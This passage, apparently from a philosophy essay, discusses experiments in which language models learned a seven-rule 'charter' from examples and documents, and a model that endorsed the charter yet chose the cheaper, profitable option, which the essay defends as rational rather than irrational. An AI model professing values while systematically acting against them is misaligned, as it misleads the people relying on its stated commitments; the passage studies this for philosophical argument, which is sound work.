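The charter could also guide behaviour that the example choices had not covered. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of its seven rules. One model that had read about all seven followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. This resembles the replication with 52 biases, because the model could have learned to follow the charter from the examples and learned what the charter required from the documents. The improvement was smaller when the documents stated that dispatchers followed those two rules but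 did not show them doing so.

Defenders of Desire-as-Belief could again reply that the model that endorsed the charter and chose profit was irrational. But its choices were systematic. When Baines and colleagues varied how much more the charter's crew cost, the model chose that crew less often as the difference grew. People who care a little about a rule and more about money behave in much the same way, and we don't usually call them irrational for it.
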